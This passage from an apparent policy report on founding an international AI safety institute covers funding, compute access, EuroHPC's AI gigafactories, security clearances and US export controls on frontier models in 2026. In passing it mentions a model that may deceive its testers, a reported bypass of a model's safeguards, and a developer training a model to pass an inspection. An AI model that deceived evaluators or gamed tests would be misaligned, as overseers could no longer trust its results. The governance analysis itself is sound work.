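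The cost of training largely explains why the two plans differ. If an endowment can spend 4 per cent of its value each year, Wallsten's institute needs about $300 million. That is realistic, since Meta put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts. The CERN for AI would cost €10–12 billion a year for its first three years, which at the same rate would require an endowment of roughly €250–290 billion. About €25 billion of the initial cost is for data centres, but AI chips last only about four years on average, so the laboratory would soon have to replace them. Nobody is likely to provide an endowment that large, so a large developer will depend on governments, investors or customers whatever its legal form.

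An endowment also protects whatever purpose the founders wrote down. Wallsten points out that political influence on an institution is strongest when its founders design it. If they gave an endowed institute a broad purpose such as "AI safety", its trustees could later decide to train models without asking any government, as long as they found the money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and added a profit-making company in 2019 because computing had become expensive and it needed far more capital than donors were giving. It had intended to develop AI from the beginning, so it was never a tester that became a developer, but its non-profit form did not keep investors out. Founders who want an endowed institute to remain a tester should restrict how it can raise money as well as what it may do.

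## Who owns the computers

An institute with legal authority to train models and money for engineers still needs thousands of processors running together for weeks or months, so its compute can limit it more than its mandate does. A lawyer may be able to interpret "safety research" broadly enough to include a large training run, but that doesn't help if the institute's machines would take seven years to finish it.

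A government can remove this limit quickly. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes how the University of Bristol set up a national AI supercomputer in a car park. The university had its first call with the British government about the project on 18 August 2023 and switched on the first 168 processors on 26 March 2024, about seven months later, which is less time than most governments would need to amend a treaty.

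How tight the limit is depends on how much compute there is, who decides what runs on it, what conditions suppliers and host countries attach, and who pays to run and replace the machines. These vary with how the institute gets its compute.

| | How much | Who decides what runs | Outside conditions | Who pays to run and replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | Fixed until the institute buys more | The institute | Chip export licences, the host's electricity | The institute |
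| Co-owning | A share, often in proportion to payment | The owners, by agreement | The same, plus the partners' terms | The owners |
| Renting | As much as the institute can afford and a company will sell | The institute, within its contract | The company's terms of use | The company, through its prices |
| Using a national facility | Whatever the facility allots | The government or the operator | Rules on eligible research | The government |
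| Receiving a gift | Whatever the donor promises | The recipient, within the donor's purpose | The donor's terms | The donor, until the gift ends |

Owning its computers gives an institute the most control, but the institute has to ask its funders for new chips every few years. Ownership also creates pressure to keep the computers in use. If testing keeps a large computer busy for only part of the year, the staff will have a good argument for training an AI model on it the rest of the time.

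Renting is the easiest way to grow, since an institute with enough money could rent thousands of processors for three months and then return them. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon, the largest cloud companies, all develop AI models or have invested in companies that do. A safety institute that rented from them would depend on firms whose models it tests.

The host country has some influence even over a machine the institute owns, because it controls the electricity supply. Bristol proposed a machine with 3,000 processors. The government asked for one as large as the site's five-megawatt supply allowed, and the suppliers fitted 5,448. At the same power per processor, 100,000 processors would need about 92 megawatts, which an institute could hardly obtain without the host government noticing.

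### What Isambard-AI could train

The time a training run takes is the computation it needs divided by the speed of the machine:

T = C / (N × p × u)

Here C is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of processors, p is the peak speed of each one, and u is the utilisation, the fraction of that speed the run achieves. Isambard-AI has 5,448 processors. A reasonable value for p is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and a well-managed run might have a utilisation of 40 per cent, so the machine would do about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second.

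The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025. The companies have not published these figures, so both estimates are uncertain. The table also includes two smaller experiments and shows how long each run would take with 5 per cent of the machine.

| Run | FLOP | Whole machine | 5 per cent of the machine |
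|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized experiment | 10²³ | 13 hours | 11 days |
| Large experiment | 10²⁴ | 5 days | 106 days |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 106 days | 5.8 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 years | 145 years |

These times assume nothing breaks and the team gets the run right on its first attempt. A real project would also need many smaller runs to choose the model's design. On the other hand, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give the machine's speed as 21 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, nearly four times the peak assumed here. That figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, which uses less precise numbers, and probably includes the speedup from a hardware shortcut that skips zeros. A team that trained in 8-bit arithmetic without the shortcut could roughly halve the times in the table.

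Isambard-AI has ample computing power for levels 1 to 3 of the five levels of activity. Even a small share of it would allow a steady series of experimental models. A training run the size of GPT-4's would have counted as frontier training in 2023, but by late 2026 it would probably be at the low end of level 4. The machine cannot support level 5. Its builders expect it to operate for five or six years, which is too short to finish a run the size of Grok 4's, and such a run would leave no capacity to serve users.

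The GPT-4-sized run would burden other users of Isambard-AI more than it would strain AISI's budget. The machine costs over £300 million across its expected life, including electricity and staff, or about £55 million a year. A run of 106 days would therefore cost about £16 million, a small part of the £360 million the government has put into AISI. But Isambard-AI gave Britain about thirty times the AI computing power that researchers had before, so AISI would be taking most of the country's public AI compute for three and a half months.

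The computing power available to other public bodies varies widely. If the American institute (CAISI) spent its entire 2026 budget of about $15 million on renting similar processors at an assumed $2.50 an hour, it could do about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of a GPT-4-sized run. The 100 million processor-hours a year that governments are considering for the new European laboratory in Paris would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming the same speed, which is enough for seven GPT-4-sized runs or more than a quarter of Grok 4's.

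### How EuroHPC came to support AI development

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a public body, already owned computers when governments gave it a role in AI development. Its members are the EU, the participating countries and some industry associations. The EU founded it in 2018 to buy supercomputers, mainly for science. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) re-established it until the end of 2033, and the new body took over the old one's assets and debts.

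Each machine sits in a computing centre in a member state, and the centre runs it under a hosting agreement. The regulation on EUR-Lex separates ownership of the machines from control of their computing time. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the most powerful machines, and the host country covers most of the rest. EuroHPC owns these machines outright, but the EU's share of the computing time matches its share of the cost, so EuroHPC can allot at most half the time and the host country allots the remainder. EuroHPC and the host co-own mid-range machines, and the EU's share of both the cost and the time is at most 35 per cent.

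The 2021 regulation also required the machines to be used mainly for "civilian applications" and mainly by publicly funded researchers, the public sector and small companies. Larger companies could buy time for commercial work at market prices, but only up to a fifth of the EU's share.

If EuroHPC had paid for half of a machine as fast as Isambard-AI, a large company training a commercial model on the EU's share could have used at most 10 per cent of the machine. At that limit, a GPT-4-sized training run would have taken 2.9 years. The rule made frontier training impractical, so EuroHPC did not need to ban it.

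In September 2023 the European Commission announced that it wanted European start-ups to train AI models on the EU's supercomputers. It chose to open EuroHPC's facilities largely because they housed the EU's most powerful computers, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) explains. An AI safety institute with a large computer could acquire new functions in the same way, whatever its founders intended.

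The amendment gave EuroHPC another objective, to develop and operate "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with staff who help people train models. EuroHPC could now buy machines designed mainly for training large general-purpose models, again with the EU paying up to half the cost. They were to be used "primarily for the development, testing, evaluation and validation" of such models and of new AI applications. Only projects to build "trustworthy and ethical" AI qualified, but most applicants would claim to meet that condition.

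Ministers also removed two limits on upgrades and listed better AI performance among the reasons for an upgrade. Under the 2021 rules, EuroHPC could upgrade a machine only once, at no more than 30 per cent of its original cost.

The EU's lawyers thought the amendment was necessary, since its preamble states that support for large-scale AI training was "not feasible under the current Regulation". EuroHPC could have argued for a broader reading of its mandate. The 2021 text already mentioned AI among the technologies that EuroHPC's applications might use, and in 2023 a Finnish team was already training a language model, Poro, on the EuroHPC machine LUMI. But EuroHPC had little reason to try, because amending the regulation was easy enough. Ministers adopted the amendment on 17 June 2024 (EuroHPC JU, 2024), only nine months after the Commission announced its plan.

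### The gigafactories

Less than two years later, EuroHPC's machines were too small for what governments wanted. According to the preamble of *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), even the most advanced AI factories could develop mainly "middle-range" models. The new regulation lets EuroHPC support "AI gigafactories", which must be able to handle very large models from development to large-scale use, a capacity that corresponds to level 5.

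The European Parliament, which ministers only had to consult, supported the proposed amendment by 604 votes to 37. It wanted to define a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, according to the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025). Ministers left that number out of the definition. The preamble instead suggests at least three to four times as many processors as the most powerful AI factories have, a threshold that can rise as the machines improve. The Council's final vote, held in writing on 15 and 16 January 2026, needed only a qualified majority, but every delegation voted in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026).

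As with ENISA, no national parliament had to ratify the change. Most governments also stood to gain, since their countries could host a site. A proposal to let an international safety institute train models would offer most members no comparable benefit.

Public bodies have less control over the gigafactories than over EuroHPC's earlier machines. The EU may pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match its contribution. A group of companies and other investors pays the rest and all the running costs. EuroHPC either owns a part proportional to the EU's contribution for at least five years or buys computing time in advance. The EU and the countries get computing time in proportion to what they paid.

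Even a minority share of such a machine is large. If a gigafactory had 100,000 processors as fast as Isambard-AI's, 17 per cent of its time would complete a GPT-4-sized training run in about 34 days. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 2.3 years on that share, or 145 days if the other partners gave up their time. Newer chips would shorten these times.

A gigafactory's operators must get certain decisions approved by the governments that pay for it, including a change of ownership, some access agreements with foreign organisations and any "significant change in the strategic purpose". The power to approve a change of purpose would also be useful to an AI safety institute that used a computing centre managed by private partners. The institute's members could reserve the right to decide whether the centre moves from testing to training, without having to manage it day to day.

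The regulation also widened access to EuroHPC's older machines. Its revised article on their use drops the sentence about civilian applications, and the preamble does not explain why. EuroHPC's objectives now also mention "security-use needs". CERN's members, by contrast, kept their exclusion of military work.

EuroHPC invited bids in July 2026 for up to seven gigafactories, to begin operating within 18 months of selection. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement and that public funding could reach €10 billion. The EU and its partners will commit to buying computing time as an "anchor customer", according to the EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). So EuroHPC, which began as an owner, seems likely to be only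 a customer at the largest sites.

Most of the public money is to come from the next EU budget, which starts in 2028, and some governments were slow to commit their share. EuroHPC extended the deadline for bids from 12 November 2026 to 3 December for one part of the call and 4 February 2027 for the other (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The buyers will depend on foreign chips, and the Commission signed letters of intent with the American suppliers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to hardware (CDE Almería, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*).

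EuroHPC provides the computers, but other organisations train the models. In February 2026 the Commission launched a competition for up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total capacity for a year, to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Each bid had to be led by a private-sector organisation that had already built models with over 100 billion parameters, so a public safety institute could not have led one (Cineca, *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*). The winning consortium, EUROPA, is led by the Italian company Domyn and will release its model openly (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

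The case is therefore strong evidence that a body with computers can quickly acquire a role in development, but weaker evidence that it will become a developer itself. An AI safety institute might acquire such a role by letting local companies train models on its machines when it doesn't need them. It might later have to test those companies' models, so its charter should address training by outside companies as well as by its own staff.

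### Priority access and a gift in Britain

By contrast, when the government launched AISI in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to Isambard-AI and other public AI machines. This moves AISI up the queue but does not give it ownership. AISI can run experiments at levels 2 and 3 without buying a supercomputer, but it needs someone else's agreement to take over a whole machine.

If AISI asked to train a GPT-4-sized model for research, the request would probably fit Isambard-AI's purpose, since AI safety is one of the machine's priority areas. Scientists who had planned to use the machine would object, but ministers control AISI and pay for the computer, so they could overrule those objections without legislation. Ministers would have more trouble justifying a model for public release, because they funded the machine for open research. They could also withdraw AISI's priority on the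 machine as easily as they granted it.

In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia pledged computing time worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own (CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*). Nvidia will provide it through British cloud companies that use its chips, so the researchers will not own the hardware. Most of the computing time is for the wider research community. The rest will support projects at Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD (led by the University of Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London). Nvidia did not name AISI as a recipient.

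At the assumed price of $2.50 per processor-hour, $50 million a year would buy 20 million hours, or about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A team that got a whole year's gift could do a training run the size of GPT-4's, but Nvidia is spreading the time across many projects. All five years of the gift would provide less than a third of the computation used to train Grok 4.

The pledge leaves room for some training. SOFAIR is exploring new designs for open-source AI, which it can hardly do without training models. A team could also train an agent to study how it fails. But Nvidia has dedicated the compute to research on safety and security, so a team that wanted to offer its agent to the public would probably need other compute. The gift may also affect British researchers' independence, because many of the companies they will study are Nvidia's customers. Even if Nvidia never interferes, researchers who hope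 for another gift in 2031 may avoid projects it would dislike.

### Charter terms for compute

Founders who want to prevent large training runs can limit each project's share of computing time. The clause might read, "No project may use more than 5 per cent of the Institute's processor time in any year without the Council's approval." On a machine like Isambard-AI, this allows each project about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, which is plenty for experiments, but a training run the size of GPT-4's would take nearly six years.

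Faster chips would loosen this limit, as they would the one in the draft clause for a 2,000-chip centre. On a machine ten times as fast, the GPT-4-sized run would take seven months. The charter should therefore require a council vote on any large replacement or upgrade, so that members can reconsider the institute's computing power every few years. EuroHPC's old limits on upgrades worked like this, but ministers could remove them by qualified majority.

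A cap on the institute's own machine does not limit its use of rented or donated compute, so a training cap should count the institute's computation wherever it runs and whoever pays for it. Any rule on large donations of money, such as those that funded the IAEA's fuel bank, should also cover donated compute and any conditions the donor attaches.

Founders who want to keep development possible should secure more than a right to train models. They could choose a site with spare electricity, let the institute rent processors and save money from year to year, and guarantee it a fixed share of a national machine. They could also add this clause: "With the Council's approval, the Institute may use the whole machine for up to 120 days in any two-year period." On Isambard-AI, that would be enough time for one training run the size of GPT-4's, but nothing close to the size of Grok 4's. The country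 that owns the machine would have to accept this term in advance, preferably in a binding agreement, because its own scientists will put pressure on it when the institute wants to use the machine.

The charter also has to settle what happens to the equipment if the members dissolve the institute. When EuroHPC closes, each machine it owns goes to the host or private partners, is sold, or is decommissioned. A host or partner that takes over a machine must pay its remaining value, and the members share any surplus in proportion to their contributions. This rule is fair for computers, but it could give the host of an AI institute a bargain. Old chips may have very little book value, while the building, cooling system and electricity connection would save the host years if it wanted to train models alone. Members who want to prevent that could require the host to pay for the site as well, or to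 accept the institute's training cap for as long as it uses the equipment.

EuroHPC's winding-up rules mainly concern hardware, because its users train the models. An institute that trains its own models would also have to dispose of their weights. Weights don't lose value on a schedule as chips do, and the members can't divide them in proportion to what each paid, since every copy is complete. If the charter treats the weights as ordinary assets, a liquidator might have to sell them to the highest bidder to pay the institute's debts. The charter should bar their sale and require the institute to delete them unless all the members agree on who may keep a copy.

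## Security clearances, staff nationality and access to model weights

An institute can have enough computers to run a frontier model but be unable to show the model's weights to half its staff. Governments largely use nationality to decide who may see their secrets, and in June 2026 the United States applied a nationality rule to two commercial AI models. Such rules limit which models an institute can study. They also affect who could later co-own a model with the institute, because a government will hesitate to pay for a model that its own experts are not allowed to examine.

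### Vetting, recognition and export rules

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information, which is information that the law protects as secret. Even an institute that only tests models needs some cleared staff. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding text of the UK institute (AISI), argues that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. For instance, a tester has to know how a weapon works to judge whether a chatbot's instructions for it would work.

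Vetting officials check a candidate's identity, criminal record and finances, and for the highest levels they also ask about foreign contacts and private life. They need records to check, so Britain normally expects about five years' residence in the country for its Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, the level for regular access to top-secret material. The United States normally clears only its own citizens. An American agency can give a foreign specialist limited access for a particular project, but only to information that the US could release to that person's government. Cleared staff also have to show that they need the information for their work.

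Governments accept one another's vetting under security agreements, most of which are between two countries. A typical agreement matches the two countries' levels of secrecy, so that British "Secret" corresponds to German "Geheim", and each government vets its own people. Twelve states would need 66 of these agreements to cover every pair, which is why NATO's members have a single one for the whole alliance. The European Space Agency and its members signed a similar agreement in 2002, which an AI institute could use as a civilian model.

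Under the principle of originator control, the state that produced classified information decides who else may have it, even if the government holding it recognises the recipient's clearance. If the United States gives Britain a classified report on how AI could help someone make a weapon, Britain needs American consent before showing it to the other members of an institute. A British report that quotes the American one carries the same restriction.

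A private company's model weights are usually trade secrets, not classified information, because American classification rules generally cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Export rules can still restrict their release. The US Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology with both civilian and military uses, treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner within the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The regulations normally exempt permanent residents and refugees. They apply a similar rule abroad, so an institute in London that received controlled American technology might need another licence to show it to a staff member from a third country.

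Governments can choose not to apply deemed-export controls. The Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from them because it worried about the effect on American business, according to Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

### A Kenyan researcher in London

Suppose a Kenyan engineer works for an international AI safety institute in London. Kenya was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, so a joint institute might well employ Kenyans. She wants to find out whether an American frontier model has learned to deceive its testers. She plans to examine which of the model's internal computations are active when it gives a false answer. She needs the weights to do this, because sending the model questions would show her only its answers.

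She has lived in Britain for two years. In this hypothetical case, Kenya has no security agreement with Britain or the United States, and the US has put the weights under export control.

| What she needs | Who decides | Obstacle | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| British clearance to enter the secure building | British government | Too short a residence | A waiver, or three more years in Britain |
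| British recognition of a Kenyan clearance | Britain and Kenya | No agreement | One agreement among all the institute's members |
| Classified notes on the dangers to test for | The government that wrote them | No consent to share them with Kenyans | A version without the secret details |
| The weights, in London | US Commerce Department | A licence for Britain may not cover her | A licence for all the institute's staff |
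| Permission to study the weights | The developer | Fear of a leak to competitors | A contract with strict limits on use |

The developer would need an export licence before showing a foreign researcher the weights, even if she flew to San Francisco to see them. A colleague with a licence also cannot run her experiment and give her the raw results if those results reveal the controlled technology.

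Until June 2026, an institute's foreign staff could at least send a model questions over the internet. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided that no technology or source code changed hands. The department took a different position in its June order to Anthropic. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such an order can also cover indirect use, for example when a company's internal software automatically passes a foreign employee's request to the model. An institute with staff from many countries would have to check its own testing software for such indirect use.

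### The access disputes of 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government was apparently worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, which had an interest in defending its product, maintained that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws.

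AISI had spent part of the previous weeks testing Fable's safeguards. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to both models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order still treated AISI's British staff as foreign nationals, and it made no exception for people with a security clearance or for officials of an allied government.

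The legal basis for the order is uncertain. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that could reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing for Mondaq, says the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. It adds that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the customer won, foreign testers could regain some remote access, but the government could still restrict the transfer of weights.

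On 26 June the Commerce Department partly lifted the order. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that a list of trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without a licence, and that the exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The exemption therefore depended on a person's employer. A Kenyan engineer at a listed American company could use the model, but a British official with the highest clearance could not if their organisation was not listed. An international institute could ask for the same treatment, so that one exemption covered all its staff.

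Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again only to a set of US organisations. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld the model from AISI, and the opposition politician Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Burnham about this in Parliament. A government spokesperson replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

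AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a similar answer in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". This suggests Anthropic was not singling out AISI. It also means AISI's record of finding faults in Anthropic's earlier models did not get it access to this one.

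According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked to review new models before AISI saw them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, American agencies must have finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra before AISI received it, and early enough for AISI to test it before its release.

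On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, and ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to more than Mythos 5.1. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan says that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In a written answer on 3 December, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the government still maintained that AISI was testing the most capable models before their release.

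AISI has no legal power to demand a model, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. A British law granting that power would help only partly. If Parliament required an American company to hand over a model that the US government had forbidden it to export, the company would probably obey the US government and delay the model's release in Britain.

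The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October also covers information-sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already recognise one another's clearances and have secure networks, so British and Canadian testers can exchange classified findings without negotiating new rules. Japan, France and Kenya belong to the network of AI safety institutes but not to the Five Eyes, so they would need separate arrangements to receive the same reports.

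Most of these disputes were about using a model that stayed on the developer's computers. AISI would find it even harder to obtain the weights, because a government cannot recall them once it has let them out, although it can cut off remote access to a model.

### Many members or frontier weights

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests how the two institutes could decide what to tell the rest of the network. She asks whether a piece of information is a company's property, and whether a leak would advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. This gives her three groups:

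- Information to share by default, such as testing standards, definitions of an AI incident, and AISI's testing software.
- Information that needs a decision each time, such as detailed test methods, forecasts of AI capabilities, and full test results for models already on the market.
- Information to withhold from the network by default, such as model weights, access to unreleased models, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

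Thurnherr allows that an institute might share some of the last group with a trusted ally. An international institute that followed her scheme could publish useful standards and help new members build testing teams, but it could not promise members that they would see the most capable models before release.

She wrote before the 2026 disputes and treated Britain as a supplier of information alongside the United States. In September, Britain, like other countries, was waiting for American permission. AISI is part of a government with extensive vetting and strong intelligence links. According to Transformer, a year earlier it had appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director. So clearances from a close ally may be necessary for access to frontier weights, but the government where the developers are based also has to agree.

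One argument for restricting membership is that the risk of a leak grows with the number of member governments. Suppose each government has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak within five years is then about 5 per cent with one government and about 45 per cent (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) with twelve. The 1 per cent is invented, and an institute could reduce the risk by keeping a single copy that no government holds. But a developer deciding whether to hand over weights worth billions of dollars will make a similar estimate.

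An institute that relies on one country's clearances avoids much of this risk, and if that country is the United States, it has a reasonable chance of getting frontier weights. But it will find it harder to bring in foreign partners. Suppose eight more governments offer to pay for a model they will own jointly. The existing staff are mostly American citizens, the building meets American security standards, and many of the files contain information that other countries may not see without American consent. The new partners would legally own part of the model but could not send their own engineers to inspect it.

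Training a model on classified information would make it harder to share with foreign partners. People can sometimes get a model to repeat parts of its training data, so the government that supplied the data would have good reason to treat the weights as classified too. The institute could not delete a classified passage from a trained model as it could from a report, so it might have to train a new model without the data before giving any foreign partner access.

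### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The United States and Britain went through a similar dispute after building the atomic bomb together. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, under an agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill made at Quebec in 1943. The following year the two leaders privately agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Most members of Congress knew nothing of this when they passed the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

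The act created a category called "restricted data", which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of their fuel, and the use of that fuel for power. Unlike ordinary classification, the restriction applied to information that private people had produced. The act also forbade exchanging information with other countries about the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. It made no exception for Britain or Canada, although scientists from both had contributed to the work.

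Britain decided in January 1947 to make its own atomic bomb and tested one in October 1952. Britain and the United States agreed in 1948 to share information on a few topics, but talks on wider cooperation suffered badly in early 1950, when Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs was a German-born physicist who had become a British citizen and gone to Los Alamos with the British team, and the Americans had relied on British assurances about him.

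Congress loosened the act in the 1950s, but full collaboration on weapons became possible only in July 1958, when Congress allowed exchanges with allies that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The two governments signed the US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before, and the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite had made the US government keener to pool resources with its allies.

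This history should worry any government that joins an AI project in another country. British scientists had helped to produce the secrets, and their prime minister had the president's promise, but Congress could end Britain's access to them by passing an ordinary law. A partner in an AI project would be safer with a published treaty than with an understanding between two leaders. The British scientists at least came home with what they had learned, whereas staff who had only sent questions to an American model would bring home much less.

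Britain also regained access by building what it had been refused. An excluded group of countries might train its own AI model partly for the same reason. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that if frontier AI proves decisive and America remains unpredictable, other democracies can secure access only by building a frontier system together. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia would be the most likely founders, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees.

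Leicht expects the US to try to break up such a coalition by offering individual members data centres and exemptions from export controls. He says readers may take his essay either as a plan or as proof that the plan cannot work. But the 2026 disputes support his point about exemptions. If Washington can restore a country's access with a letter, it can make that letter conditional on the country staying out of a rival project.

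### Euratom's classifications and the IAEA's duty of confidence

Euratom has its own system for classifying information, set out in Article 24 of its 1957 treaty. The system covers knowledge that Euratom acquires through its research programme and that could harm a member state's defence if it became public. The Commission gives the information a provisional level of secrecy and sends it to the member states, which have three months to say what level they want. The highest level any of them requests then applies. The Council can lower it afterwards only by unanimous agreement.

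The member states did most of the vetting of people themselves, but the organisation set the rules on secrecy, so no single state's law determined who could take part. In an AI institute with this arrangement, the most cautious government would set the level of secrecy. If one member of twelve wanted to classify a paper on how training makes models deceptive, the other eleven could not publish it. The institute could reduce this drawback by letting a classification expire after two years unless two-thirds of the members renewed it.

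The IAEA relies instead on a duty of confidence. Article VII of its statute forbids the Director General and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information learned through their work, or to take instructions from any government. It also requires the Director General to recruit mainly for competence and integrity, with attention to geographical spread. Staff do not need a clearance from a particular country, which helps the Agency employ people from nearly all its members.

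The International Atomic Energy Agency's system works for ordinary inspections because the inspected state controls how much it reveals and can refuse a particular inspector. It does not work for weapon designs, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the nuclear powers from sharing with other countries. When the Agency examined South Africa's abandoned weapons programme in 1993, it added experts from countries that already had nuclear weapons. A promise of confidentiality may be enough for an AI institute that handles companies' test results, but a developer would want much stronger protection for its weights.

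### Designs that allow both

Some founders will want an institute that can admit many countries now and still work with frontier weights later. CERN can admit many countries with little need for secrecy because its convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI institute that holds dangerous models cannot publish everything, so it has to restrict most members' access to the weights.

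One option is to divide the institute into an open section and a cleared one. The open section would develop tests, train small models and employ people from any member state. The cleared section would hold weights and classified material in a separate building, with its own network. The institute could use Thurnherr's groups to divide the work roughly, and a committee from both sections could decide doubtful cases.

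A cleared section would make the members unequal. If three of twelve countries supply all the cleared staff, the other nine pay for research they cannot check. The cleared section might announce that a model is too dangerous to release without being able to show them why. Its researchers could also know that an open experiment is pointless and be unable to tell their colleagues. The founders could let each member nominate one vetted auditor to inspect the cleared section, but that would again give all twelve governments access to it.

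The institute could also vet its own staff by one standard for all nationalities. Our Kenyan engineer would face the same questions as a British colleague. The institute could check her identity, qualifications, finances and conflicts of interest, but it would have no police or intelligence files of its own. It would have to ask Kenya for them, and other members might not trust the reply. NATO and the European Union leave most vetting to their member states for much the same reason. The Fuchs case is a warning about relying on a partner's vetting, though Britain's own checks had also failed to identify him.

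Vetting by the institute would be useless for gaining access to the weights of American models unless the US Commerce Department accepted it. This vetting would be more valuable if the institute later trained its own model, because the members could then decide jointly who may see the weights, subject to any restrictions attached to imported chips or data.

The founders could also leave the weights with the developer and have the research run there. The engineer would write a program that examines the model's internal computations, the developer would run it on its own computers, and she would receive the results. To stop anyone from smuggling out the weights, the developer could limit how much data leaves. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the institute could receive one gigabyte of results a day, it would need 2,000 days, or about five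 and a half years, to extract a full copy. If the weights were compressed to a quarter of that size, extraction would still take 500 days.

Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a stricter version of this idea to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. Their equipment measured the plutonium behind an "information barrier" and showed inspectors only whether it had passed, which kept the weapon's design secret. A developer could likewise let a tester's program return only a yes or no to an agreed question, such as whether a model contains a known hidden behaviour.

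A pass-or-fail answer is useful for inspection but poor for research, because researchers often do not know in advance what they are looking for. Keeping the weights at the developer also lets the developer see each experiment, so it could train the next model to pass, delay work that might embarrass it, or end the arrangement. Export rules would still matter, since the June order treated even remote use as an export. This design is the quickest of these to set up, but the institute learns the least from it about holding and protecting a frontier model of its own.

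A charter could combine parts of all three. Its security article might say:

1. The Institute shall keep model weights only in its secure section, or study them on the developer's premises.
2. Nationals of any member state may work in the secure section if their government has vetted them to the agreed standard and no member objects, with reasons, within 60 days.
3. A member that controls the export of AI models shall license them to the Institute for all its vetted staff, whatever their nationality.
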